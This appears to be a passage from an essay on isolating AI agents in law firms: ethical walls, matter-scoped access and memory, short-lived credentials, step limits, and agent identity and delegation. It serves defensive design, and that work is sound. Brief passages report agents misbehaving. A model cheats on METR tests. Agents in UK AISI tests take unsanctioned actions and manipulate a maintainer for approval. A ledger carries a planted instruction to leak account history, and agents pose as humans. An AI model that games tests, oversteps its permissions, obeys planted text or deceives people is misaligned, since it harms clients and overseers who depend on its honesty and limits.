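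If a screen fails, a court can disqualify the entire firm, and the client has to find new lawyers in the middle of a case. Very little exposure can create the problem. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (2020) describes a 2009 case, *O'Donnell v. Robert Half*, in which an associate had spent 7.2 hours on the defence of a wage claim. The court found that the associate was not substantially involved but had received substantial material information about defence strategy. Under the Massachusetts rule, either substantial involvement or substantial material information rules out a screen. A screen can also fail despite thorough measures, as in a case reported by the legal ethics blog bernabepr (2015), where the court held a firm's screen around a newly hired paralegal ineffective.

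These rules predate AI agents. In *Agents and Ethical Walls* (2026), Gabe Pereyra, a co-founder of Harvey, argues that an agent's context from one matter contaminates its work on a matter across the wall. Pereyra calls this "unambiguously" the answer under current ethics rules, which is too strong. The closest guidance is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, on generative AI. In a passage quoted by Zuva, a contract-analysis company, the opinion warns that tools which learn from what lawyers enter may improperly disclose one client's information, even if only lawyers at the same firm use them. According to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*, lawyers must consider who could access the information both inside and outside the firm. This supports treating an agent's memory as a possible way for information to cross a wall, but it doesn't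 settle whether a court would disqualify a firm because an agent, rather than a lawyer, had read the file.

If a lawyer leaves a firm and takes a client along, the ABA's Rule 1.10 generally allows the firm to act against that client later, unless the matter is the same or substantially related and a remaining lawyer has material confidential information. The ABA wrote this rule for people, who take their memories with them when they leave. An agent that worked with the lawyer may still hold what the lawyer knew, and anyone who can question the agent arguably has that information too.

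### Enforcement at retrieval

Pereyra wants software to enforce walls at three points: when the agent retrieves a document, when the system assembles the model's context, and when the agent produces output. To enforce the wall at retrieval, the system attaches a matter number to the agent's credential, and the document store returns only files with that number.

The check has to cover every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a live test, on 30 May 2026, of a memory service that divided each customer's agents into groups. An agent with a low trust level fetched a record belonging to another group. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the route for fetching a record by its number checked only that the record belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. The equivalent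 fault in a law firm would let an agent working on one matter fetch documents from another, because the system would check only that the documents belonged to the firm.

Overlapping checks make such a fault less dangerous. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Mudgal and colleagues, who traced leaks between users to a pooled memory store that returned other people's entries. In their tests with synthetic users, three measures each blocked the leak, and a firm can use them together: dividing the store, filtering by owner, and rechecking the ownership of returned entries.

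### Working context and memory

Once a document has entered the model's context, a later check cannot undo that. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for what may enter. The system labels each stored item F with its audience, Aud(F), the set of people present when the agent recorded it. The item may enter the context only if everyone in the current conversation, the set V, was also in that audience (V ⊆ Aud(F)).

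For example, an agent that records a fact on a call between the partner and Alder's finance director may use it the next time those two speak, but not if Alder's banker joins them. The rule also limits the damage from text that an attacker plants in the agent's memory, because the text can reach only people who were in the conversation where the attacker planted it.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant whose owner may see everything, so it has the same gap as inherited access. When the partner works alone with the agent, V contains only the partner. The partner was in the audience for Birch's board paper, so the rule allows the paper in. A firm can close the gap by adding matters to the labels. Let M(F) be the set of matters for which the firm has cleared item F, and let m be the current matter. The item may enter only if m ∈ M(F) and V ⊆ Aud(F). The first condition keeps Birch's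 paper out of Alder's work, and the second enforces walls between people.

In Liu's tests on 79 synthetic scenarios, every permitted fact entered the context and no forbidden fact did. Liu acknowledges that the exclusion of forbidden facts follows from the design, because the rule tests set membership instead of relying on a model that might make mistakes. The result is evidence that the software applied the rule correctly, but it provides little evidence about forged or outdated labels, which Liu leaves for later work.

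Any rule of this kind is hard to apply to summaries. If an agent writes a profile of a company from several matters, nobody can check afterwards which sentence came from which file. Liu's system withholds such mixed summaries from everyone except the owner. A law firm should also withhold them from any agent working on a single matter, because the information would pass between matters through the partner.

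### Output checks

A filter on the finished work runs after the model has already seen the information, and it misses many leaks. A filter that searched Alder's memo for Birch's name would not flag a recommendation of 10%. In a medical-records example from *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several people, some systems chose to withhold or redact a protected record, but their written replies still revealed or confirmed the record's type.

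*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) treats a stored fact's influence on a model's output as a leak, even if the model never mentions the fact. It tests whether an observer can tell from the output that the fact was in the context.

Telling the model to be discreet may also make its work less complete. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on office tasks that mixed essential and sensitive information, and found that conveying more of the essential information correlated with leaking more of the sensitive information (0.40). Keeping the other client's file out of the context avoids that trade-off. Output checks are still useful, mainly for catching a document addressed to someone outside the matter.

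### Failing closed

Software sometimes cannot determine whether an agent may open a document, for example because the matter number is missing or the permissions server does not respond. A system that refuses access in that case is said to fail closed. According to Pereyra, document systems often fail open instead, granting access and logging it for later review. He considers this reasonable for a person who would notice having opened the wrong file, but catastrophic for an agent that reads hundreds of documents before anyone looks at the log. He wants the agent to skip the document and flag the uncertainty.

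The flag matters because an agent that fails closed leaves work incomplete. If an agent can confirm its permission for only 388 of the 400 contracts in a data room, it should state in its report that it did not review the other 12. A partner who relied on the report without knowing this might miss a clause serious enough to stop the deal.

But a flag can disclose a secret. If the agent tells Alder's lawyer that the firm holds a restricted file on the company Alder wants to buy, the lawyer may well infer that a rival bidder is also a client. Liu's software avoids this by giving the same "not found" response whether a record is absent or off limits. A firm can combine the two approaches by telling the lawyer about gaps in the matter's own files, while sending details of restricted files only to the staff who manage conflicts.

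Failing closed offers no protection when the system returns a definite but wrong answer. A document with the wrong matter number passes the check, and so does a lawyer whose permission should have been cancelled an hour ago.

### The Harvey, Intapp and Clio designs

Harvey and Clio both sell legal AI products, and each recommends a design that suits its own business. In an essay published on 12 March 2026, Pereyra argues that every agent, document and conversation should belong to a specific matter, and that the matter should be a "hard security boundary" rather than a tag. He also argues that an AI company should use the ethical walls in the systems that firms already have, chiefly Intapp's, rather than build its own conflicts system.

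Intapp sells software that manages conflicts and walls, and by its own count more than 70 of the hundred largest US firms use its walls product. When it announced its partnership with Harvey in February, Intapp acknowledged that compliance inside AI platforms had depended on users following the rules on their own. A lawyer could put a matter's documents into a shared AI workspace and invite a colleague who was walled off from that matter, and the document system would not detect it.

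Harvey (2026) launched the connection on 23 July. When a firm creates or changes a wall in Intapp, Harvey copies it automatically. Harvey cannot edit the wall, and Harvey blocks access to anything it cannot confirm. Both systems keep logs, which a firm would need to show a court that a wall had worked. The connection requires the cloud version of Intapp's product and a separate connector licence. Legora, a rival of Harvey's, announced in August that it would introduce a similar integration with Intapp in phases.

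The feature launched in July does less than the March essay called for. It controls what each lawyer may see, and an early-access notice, Harvey's *Ethical Walls*, describes it as restricting sharing according to a user's access to matters. An agent still inherits its user's access, although the walls between users are much better. The feature would stop a screened colleague from reading Birch's board paper, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent from using the paper for Alder when the partner works for both. Pereyra advises firms to ask vendors whether an agent's access covers a single matter or everything the user can open, and firms should ask Harvey too.

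Clio's *Your Legal AI Should Inherit Your Matter Permissions* argues against linking separate systems at all. Its AI product, Clio Work, can take its access rules from Clio Manage, the practice management system where a firm already keeps its matters. Clio argues that when two systems are linked, the firm must match users, matters and documents across both, and every extra copy of the permissions can fall out of date. If a firm walls off an associate from a matter at nine and the copy updates at ten, the AI system applies the old permissions for an hour.

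This is a good argument for a firm that keeps everything in Clio. Large firms usually store documents elsewhere and use several AI tools, so they need some connection between systems, and Intapp applies one set of ethical walls to all of them. Clio's AI also inherits the user's access. Lawyers normally open a matter before asking a question, which may confine the search to that matter in practice, but Clio promises only to limit it to matters the user may open. Clio adds that firms remain responsible for their own ethical walls.

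### Independent tests of leakage

Neither company's account includes an independent test of how often information crosses between matters. Academic tests rarely measure this either. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) explains that benchmarks usually clear an agent's memory between tasks, so they cannot detect leaks from one session to the next. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism.

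*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It gave a team of agents one task containing private marker strings, then a second task in the same session, and counted the markers that reappeared word for word. The rate ranged from 2.6% for GPT 4.1 mini to 4.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small, fairly old models, and the tasks were in software and data engineering. The count also leaves out paraphrases, so it would have missed Birch's 10% unless the agent had quoted the marked text.

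Other tests show how models behave when their context already contains information they should not share. CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model a synthetic person's stored details and a task such as applying for a bank loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark labels each detail as either necessary for the task or inappropriate to share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that models disclosed inappropriate details at rates of up to 69%. The figure does not transfer to law firms, because it measures how often one person's details go to the wrong recipient rather than how often one client's details go to another client. It is still a strong reason not to rely on a model's judgement about what to withhold.

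A firm can adapt Mazumder and colleagues' method by planting distinctive but harmless facts in one test matter, running agents on a second matter where those facts would be useful, and looking for them in both the model's context and the final drafts. Checking the context would catch facts that the agent read but did not repeat.

### What an agent may remember

Matter-level permissions achieve little if the agent's memory carries over between matters. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that chat assistants usually add stored memories to the model's context at the start of each conversation. A note that an agent saved on Birch's deal could therefore be in the model's context before Alder's work begins, without the agent searching for it.

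An agent can safely carry a lawyer's style preferences from one engagement to the next. "Keep memos under two pages," for example, reveals nothing about a client. But "Always ask for a 10% cap" might reveal something about Birch if the lawyer adopted it because of a decision by Birch's board. Preferences that belong to the client, such as a wish for summaries in plain English, should stay with that client's work.

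Client facts should stay with their matter. In *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, Misra and Kapoor describe a design for Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel in which software uses the file's own records to identify the matter a memory belongs to, labels the memory with that matter when it is saved, and repeats the check every time the memory is read. They say this makes leaks between matters impossible, but that is true only if the file is in the right matter and nothing bypasses the check. The memory service that did not apply its own groups shows how the second condition can fail.

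Know-how is the hardest to classify, and Misra and Kapoor consider it the most valuable. Their example is a senior litigator who, on a particular kind of motion, always checks first whether later courts have criticised the controlling cases. They want an agent to record how each piece of work went and find patterns, such as a drafting approach that stays in the signed document nine times in ten. Calculating that rate requires information from multiple matters, so the design needs an exception to its separation between them. Misra and Kapoor propose that a knowledge manager approve each pattern before reuse, and they ask practitioners whether teams should share patterns at all.

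An agent's methods can also reveal confidential information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that learns one scientist's preferred experimental settings and saves them in a shared playbook, where they hint at unpublished research. Similarly, a new section on buying battery companies in a merger playbook could reveal a client's plans. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a shared memory that separates reusable experience from personal preferences, but its ethics statement calls for consent and safeguards before anyone uses it outside the laboratory.

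### Hard cases for matter-level access

Conflict checks have to cover every client, so an agent confined to one matter cannot run them itself. Without reading the other files, it can send the names of the parties to a separate conflicts system, which compares them with the firm's records and passes any match to conflicts staff. The agent learns only whether it may continue. A refusal still suggests that another client has an interest, so staff should handle sensitive cases themselves.

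Precedent banks are collections of old documents that lawyers reuse as models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes such a bank as long-lived memory that every later draft draws on. A contract that a lawyer added in 2019 may still contain the client's prices or an unusual concession. Errors also spread through the bank, and Walker warns that one superseded clause could affect dozens of matters. An agent confined to one matter should therefore have access only to precedents that somebody has cleaned and dated.

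Misfiled documents can give an agent information from another engagement even when the software works as designed. If a secretary saves Birch's board paper in Alder's folder, the software will give it Alder's matter number and let the agent read it. A person might notice the wrong name on the first page and stop. A firm can add a program that compares the parties named in each document with those listed for the matter and holds back any document that doesn't match. This will catch some mistakes, but it will also delay legitimate documents about third parties. Removing a misfiled document from the folder isn't enough, because the agent may have already saved facts from it in memory.

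When related matters belong to one client, there is no second client to protect, and strict separation could make the advice worse. Alder, for example, may want its lawyers to use what they learned defending an employment claim when they advise on its purchase. But the claim file might contain medical records that a court has restricted, or complaints about the executive running the purchase. The firm can clear particular documents for both matters, which in the earlier notation adds the purchase to M(F) for those documents alone. Opening the whole client folder would be quicker but would expose any medical records in it.

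Access controls cannot isolate what a model has already learned. If a firm trains a model on its files, facts from those files may end up in the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. Those facts are not labelled with matter numbers in the weights, so a permission check cannot filter out the ones from Birch's board paper. Training on harmless material is also risky. *Privacy Collapse* finds that ordinary additional training can make a model worse at distinguishing which memories are appropriate to share. The safest course is to keep client files out of training and to store reusable knowledge as text, which a lawyer can read, correct and delete.

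### The firm's accumulated knowledge

The main objection to isolation is that clients pay for experience. A buyer hires a firm that has handled fifty similar purchases because its lawyers know what sellers usually concede. If the agent on the next purchase starts without any of that earlier work, the client loses part of what it is paying for. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that agents need past filings, client-specific data and the firm's own work product to be accurate. Some firms have tried a compromise for their human lawyers, restricting only a matter's most sensitive documents and leaving the rest open for knowledge management, as Intapp describes in an older product brief. That is riskier with agents, which can piece together a secret from many documents that seem harmless separately.

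Firms can meet much of the objection with cleared precedents. A lawyer removes the client's facts from a good contract, checks that it reflects current law and releases it for use in every matter. The agent can then draw on the firm's best drafting without seeing the client files it came from. Clearing documents takes work, so most firms will probably clear only those they use often.

One-way transfer extends the idea from documents to lessons from past work. Information can move from a matter to the shared store after a person approves it, but an agent working from that store cannot access the matter. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a legal agent that improves its own methods in roughly this way. The part that learns receives redacted records of earlier work and reasons for failure with identifying details removed, but no client identities or facts from the source files. A separate gate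 then checks each proposed change for leaks, blocks automatic promotion of conclusions about a particular task, and rejects any edit that helps only the matter it came from.

The *O'Donnell* case shows the limits of redaction. The associate had learned a defence strategy, and a strategy can remain clear after every name is removed. A lesson such as "Employers in this position settle once the judge certifies the class" is ordinary experience if it comes from forty cases, but reveals a client's plan if it comes from only one. The approver therefore needs to know how many clients a lesson came from, and should reject it if a lawyer in the field could identify the client.

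The approver can also let information cross the wall, because a knowledge manager who reviews lessons from every matter sees both sides of every conflict. A firm can reduce this risk by having someone on the original matter clean the lesson before the knowledge manager sees it. Misra and Kapoor haven't settled whether a knowledge manager or a senior lawyer should make the final decision. For a lesson from a walled matter, a lawyer inside the wall should decide whether it may leave, since that lawyer knows what the client would regard as secret.

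## Limiting how long an agent may act

Matter-level permissions control which files an agent can reach, but they stay in force after the work is done unless something ends them.

### Four durations

Suppose the engagement for Alder's purchase lasts five months, from the engagement letter to the closing. The agent's assignment, reviewing the target's contracts, takes three weeks of that time. The agent does the review in many runs, each a continuous period of work lasting perhaps 40 minutes. The credential that opens the data room might last only 15 minutes, so the software would have to renew it twice to finish a 40-minute run.

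Using one duration for everything causes problems. A credential that lasts as long as the engagement would still open the data room months after the agent finished its review. If the assignment ended with every run, a lawyer would have to reauthorise the same review each evening and would soon stop reading the requests.

An agent's authority can end at a set time, on an event, or when somebody revokes it. A set time is the most dependable because nobody has to remember to end the access. The data room refuses access once the credential's expiry time has passed. But the credential can outlast the need for it. If Alder abandons the purchase on Tuesday, a credential that expires on Friday works for three more days.

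Expiry on an event suits legal work better than expiry on a fixed date, because engagements end when a deal closes or a client leaves. A firm can also end an agent's authority when the supervising lawyer leaves. But the event has to be recorded in the software, and a matter may stay open in the firm's records for months while someone collects the final bill. A firm that relies on events therefore also needs a time limit as a backstop.

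Revocation is for unplanned events, such as the theft of a laptop. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) promotes a design that can revoke one token, every token an agent holds, every token for a task, or every token in a delegation chain, which is the record of who passed authority to whom. Revoking the whole chain matters when an agent has handed work to other agents, which might otherwise keep acting after the first agent loses its access.

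Artis calls for a revocation to reach every system within 30 seconds. The same design lets a server verify a chain of authority offline, without consulting a central register. A server that relied on that check alone could not detect that the firm had revoked a token, and would accept the token until it expired. Each time an agent tries to send or file something, the server should therefore confirm with the firm's system that the token has not been revoked. The firm should also test that revocation works.

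### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a design in August 2026 that ties each credential to one task. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, treats every run as a separate agent, so tomorrow night's run of the same job is a new task with new authority. Applied to Alder's contract review, the design would work like this:

1. A lawyer approves a template for the job. It lets the agent search a public database of company filings, read the contracts in the data room and save one table in the matter's folder.
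2. When a run starts, software outside the model sets a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do. If T is the set of actions in the template, L what the lawyer may do, S what the agent service may do, and P what the firm and the data room's owner allow, the ceiling is T ∩ L ∩ S ∩ P.
3. The software issues a credential within that ceiling, which expires no later than the run ends. It ties the credential to a secret key that the model never receives, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.
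4. Before each action, the software checks the exact request against the ceiling. It refuses anything that the ceiling does not include.
5. If the credential is about to expire, the software can renew it after checking the original ceiling again. Renewal cannot add a permission or take the run past its maximum lifetime.
6. When the agent requests protected data, the software holds the data back until it has removed whatever permissions the policy says must go. Those permissions do not return during the run.

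Silverlock calls the last mechanism the Trust Ratchet, because an agent's permissions can shrink during a run but never grow. His example is a finance agent that has ten minutes each night to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers. At first it can also contact the processor's support desk. Once the agent fetches the report, the software removes its access to the support desk, and every control point must confirm the change before the model sees any of the report. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and when the agent tries to follow it, the software blocks the attempt.

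In Alder's review, the agent would lose access to the public database before it read the first contract, since a search query can carry confidential text out of the firm. It therefore could not look up an unfamiliar company it found in a contract. Even the partner could not restore the permission during that run. The partner would have to authorise a new task in a fresh environment, and any contract text that went with it would normally bring the same restrictions. This will annoy lawyers, who often move back and forth between documents and research, but the restriction is reasonable when the documents belong to the other side.

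Silverlock acknowledges that information can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or by a route the software does not control. He also says that the design does not solve the problem of one agent serving people with different permissions. A deal team would have to give each lawyer a separate run or limit the agent to what all of them may see. The paper gives a worked example but no test results, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design needs. The logic is sound, but a firm would have to find out for itself how often the restrictions block legitimate work.

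### What a shorter credential protects

Suppose a firm replaces a key that lasts 90 days with a token that lasts 15 minutes. If a thief copies the credential at a random moment in its life, the key has an average of 45 days left before it expires, while the token has seven and a half minutes.

Making credentials expire quickly greatly reduces the risk from any that people leave behind. Silverlock notes that credentials can remain in a computer's memory, logs or program settings long after the work is over. Quick expiry also reduces the risk from accumulated permissions.

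A short token lifetime does little to prevent harm that happens quickly. Software can copy a folder in seconds, and an agent needs only one call to email the wrong person. A thief who controls the computer that requests renewals can keep requesting them. If the firm doesn't limit how long renewals can continue, 8,640 consecutive 15-minute tokens give an agent the same 90 days of access as the old key. The firm could at least stop that agent at its next renewal if each renewal includes a check that the matter is still open.

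Cutting a token's life below 15 minutes brings smaller gains, and most firms would gain more from finding their remaining 90-day keys. Artis sets a default of five minutes and points out that an agent that finishes in two minutes leaves a 15-minute token valid for another 13. Moving from 15 minutes to five reduces exposure in the average theft by five minutes, but it requires three times as many renewals, any of which can fail.

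### Whether longer work is less reliable

Another argument for time limits is that agents become less reliable the longer they work. The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing experts at work. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

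The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not justify leaving an agent alone for 16 hours.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of t hours would be 0.5^(t/H), where H is its 50% horizon. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length H × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.322H. A 16-hour 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours.

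The reported 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that quotes METR's data file, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. That includes 5.2, so this one model could still fit a constant failure rate. But all six recent models that Metavert lists have a shorter 80% horizon than the formula predicts:

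| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate (hours) | Reported 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

These six results are not independent, because the models attempted the same tasks and METR fitted the same kind of curve to each model's results. METR (2026) also warns that the curve has only two parameters, so better performance on the longest tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

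The most likely explanation is that failure depends heavily on the particular task, not just on its length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this will fail at some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon, and complete some long ones.

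OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from real work that fit this explanation. In October, agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and they would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

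Measurements of the longest tasks have become less certain. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how the researchers scored the cheating. Metavert reports a result of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

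METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful.

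In some newer evidence, agents perform even worse. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

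Little of this concerns law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on work in 11 fields, including law, and the best model scored 12% overall. A Turkish report on the results, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, adds that each task had an eight-hour limit and that every model scored zero in law. These scores are a reason for caution about giving agents whole legal projects, but they don't show whether the models would have done better on shorter legal tasks.

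Longer tasks fail more often, largely because they tend to be harder. Giving an agent smaller tasks and checking the work between them should help, but a credential that expires sooner will not improve the agent's work on the same task.

Some long legal jobs are easy to divide. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A review of 400 contracts is similar, so a firm can split it across many agent runs and lose little. Negotiating one agreement over several weeks is harder to divide because each draft depends on what both sides said about the previous one.

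### Zittrain's time to live

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in 2024 that agents should have a built-in lifespan. In a podcast that October, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he explained that he took the idea from the way data crosses the internet. Routers pass each packet of data from one to the next, and in a badly configured network a packet could circle for ever. Each packet therefore has a "time to live", a maximum number of hops after which a router discards it.

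Zittrain wanted an agent to stop in the same way after a set number of steps, until a person restarted it. Some kinds of agent could have more steps than others, and a label showing a million steps would signal to other systems that the agent needed caution. He worried about agents that outlast anyone's interest in them. Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance, start an agent and forget about it. In a law firm, an associate might set an agent to watch a court docket and then join another firm.

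Despite its name, time to live counts steps rather than minutes. A firm should set a step limit to restrict how much an agent can do, since a fast agent can take a great many steps in 15 minutes. It should also set an expiry time to restrict how long a stolen credential works. Applying limits across the whole internet, as Zittrain had in mind, would need a common standard, but a firm can impose both on its own agents without anyone else's agreement.

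### Long cases, queued jobs and deadlines

Litigation can last for years. An agent that checks a court docket every night for three years will run 1,095 times, and no lawyer will read that many approval requests carefully. Silverlock compares this to the Windows feature that asked users to confirm so many actions that they clicked yes without reading. He would have a person approve a template for the runs and let the software authorise each run within it.

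For a lawsuit, the template itself should lapse at the end of each stage, or every three months if that comes sooner. The supervising lawyer can then review what the agent did and remove permissions it never used. Silverlock cautions that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. For example, an agent should not lose the ability to alert the duty partner at night just because it has never needed to.

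If the supervising lawyer leaves, the design can stop the agent automatically. The ceiling includes only what that lawyer may do, so once the firm closes the lawyer's account, the next run has no permissions. This fails if the firm's scheduler starts the runs from a general account that isn't tied to any one person. Stopping the agent also leaves the docket unwatched, so the firm has to assign the job to another lawyer on the day the first one leaves.

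An agent can also schedule an action that runs after its authority has ended. Suppose its credential expires at midnight, but it has already scheduled an email to the other side for 8 a.m. The mail server has the message and will send it, even if Alder calls off the deal at seven. A firm can prevent this by keeping scheduled actions in its own queue and checking the agent's authority again before releasing each one. Revoking the agent's authority should also cancel anything still in the queue.

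Expiry can itself harm a client. Suppose an appeal is due at midnight, and the agent starts uploading the documents at 11.50 p.m. with five minutes left in its maximum lifetime. The Agent Access Model does not allow an extension, so the upload stops at 11.55 and a lawyer has five minutes to file the appeal by hand. Before the agent starts a filing, the software should compare the agent's remaining time with the deadline and block the filing if the agent may not finish it. A lawyer who can log in to the court's system should be on call.

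The agent should not be able to extend its own authority in an emergency, because someone could plant text in a document to convince it that an emergency exists. After an interrupted filing, a person should check the court's system before trying again, since the first attempt may have gone through.

### Deleting the agent's memory and keeping the client's file

When an engagement ends, confidentiality is a reason to delete everything the agent remembers about it. But lawyers generally have to keep a client's file afterwards for a period that varies between jurisdictions, and they must not destroy documents that may be needed in a court case. If the agent's memory contains the only note of why Alder accepted an unusual clause, deleting that memory may destroy part of the file.

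Firms can avoid most of this conflict by moving records out of the agent's memory before deleting it. The client file should contain whatever a lawyer would have kept if a junior had done the work, including the client's instructions, the advice and the reasons for important decisions. Once someone has checked that the copies open, the firm can revoke the agent's access, delete its memory and keep the closed file where no agent can search it. The vendor must also delete any copies it holds, and the firm should put this in the contract before the work begins.

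An activity log cannot replace the file. Artis would log only descriptive details and hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of a document. A hash can show whether a memo has changed, but it can't be used to recreate the memo. More detailed logs have their own risks, and Silverlock points out that privacy and retention rules apply to them too. He argues that logs can be useful without a copy of every prompt and response.

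It is difficult to decide whether to keep the full record of what the agent read and wrote. If Alder later sues over a clause the review missed, that record may be the best evidence of what went wrong, but until then it is another copy of Alder's secrets. A sensible compromise is for the firm to keep the drafts and a list of the documents the agent opened, with their versions, for as long as it keeps the file. The firm can delete the rest sooner, unless it already expects a dispute.

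## Anonymous action and agent identity

A firm can revoke an agent's authority only if it can tell which agent is acting and who gave it that authority. Many organisations can't tell, because their agents work through people's accounts.

### Anonymity inside and outside the firm

Inside a firm, an agent is anonymous when nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the account's owner took an action. Suppose the partner handling Alder's purchase lets an agent use the partner's login. The document system records that the partner opened a board paper at 9.14 p.m. The entry would look the same whether the partner, the agent or a thief with the partner's password had opened it.

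*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. SC Media cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a human's. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that most organisations have unapproved agents, often without the directors' knowledge, though it presents this as a general understanding and gives no figures. An unapproved agent is unlikely to have its own account, so it will probably use a person's.

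Outside the firm, an agent is anonymous when a court, opponent or client does not know that an agent is acting, or does not know whom it is acting for. If an agent agrees to extend a deadline by email from a partner's address, the recipient knows which firm sent the email but not that an agent wrote it. When a program downloads 400 contracts through a guest account shared by bidders, the seller can easily see that it is software but cannot tell which bidder it works for.

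Sometimes the agent itself misleads people. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that John Fiske, who leads a discussion group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, warned that agents posing as human users are one of the biggest risks. Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) reports that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including a campaign to manipulate a software maintainer into giving approval.

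### Separate identities and authenticated delegation

The remedy for anonymous action starts with a separate identity for each agent. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. SC Media's commentary adds that each agent needs a human owner.

Agents are harder to identify than employees because a firm can copy them. If a firm starts 20 copies of a review agent, one identifier for the product will not show which copy opened a file. Each run needs its own identifier, as in Cloudflare's practice of treating every run as a separate agent.

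*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is attempting. In the proposed design, the person issues a delegation credential containing the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the person. A cryptographic signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the credential.

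The design extends OAuth 2.0, a standard people use when they let an app read their calendar, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity. The link between an agent and a person can be as simple as an email account. That is weak evidence of identity for legal work, since anyone who takes over the mailbox could authorise an agent. A firm would do better to use its own staff accounts, which it issues and can close.

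Describing the agent's abilities in the credential can prevent mistakes as well as deception. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal is set up as if the agent had all the doctor's abilities, so it sends a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video. A data room could use the same information to warn a buyer's lawyers that their agent cannot read the handwritten amendments on scanned leases.

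### One document request through three delegations

Suppose the review agent on Alder's purchase needs contract 212 from the data room. It delegates the search to a search agent, which fetches the contract with a retrieval tool. Authority therefore passes from the partner to the review agent, then to the search agent, then to the retrieval tool.

1. The partner signs in and starts the review agent. The firm's identity server issues a token that names both the partner and the review agent.
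2. When the review agent calls the search agent, it keeps its own token and requests a new one for the search agent. The new token still names the partner, and nests the review agent's identity inside the record as the caller.
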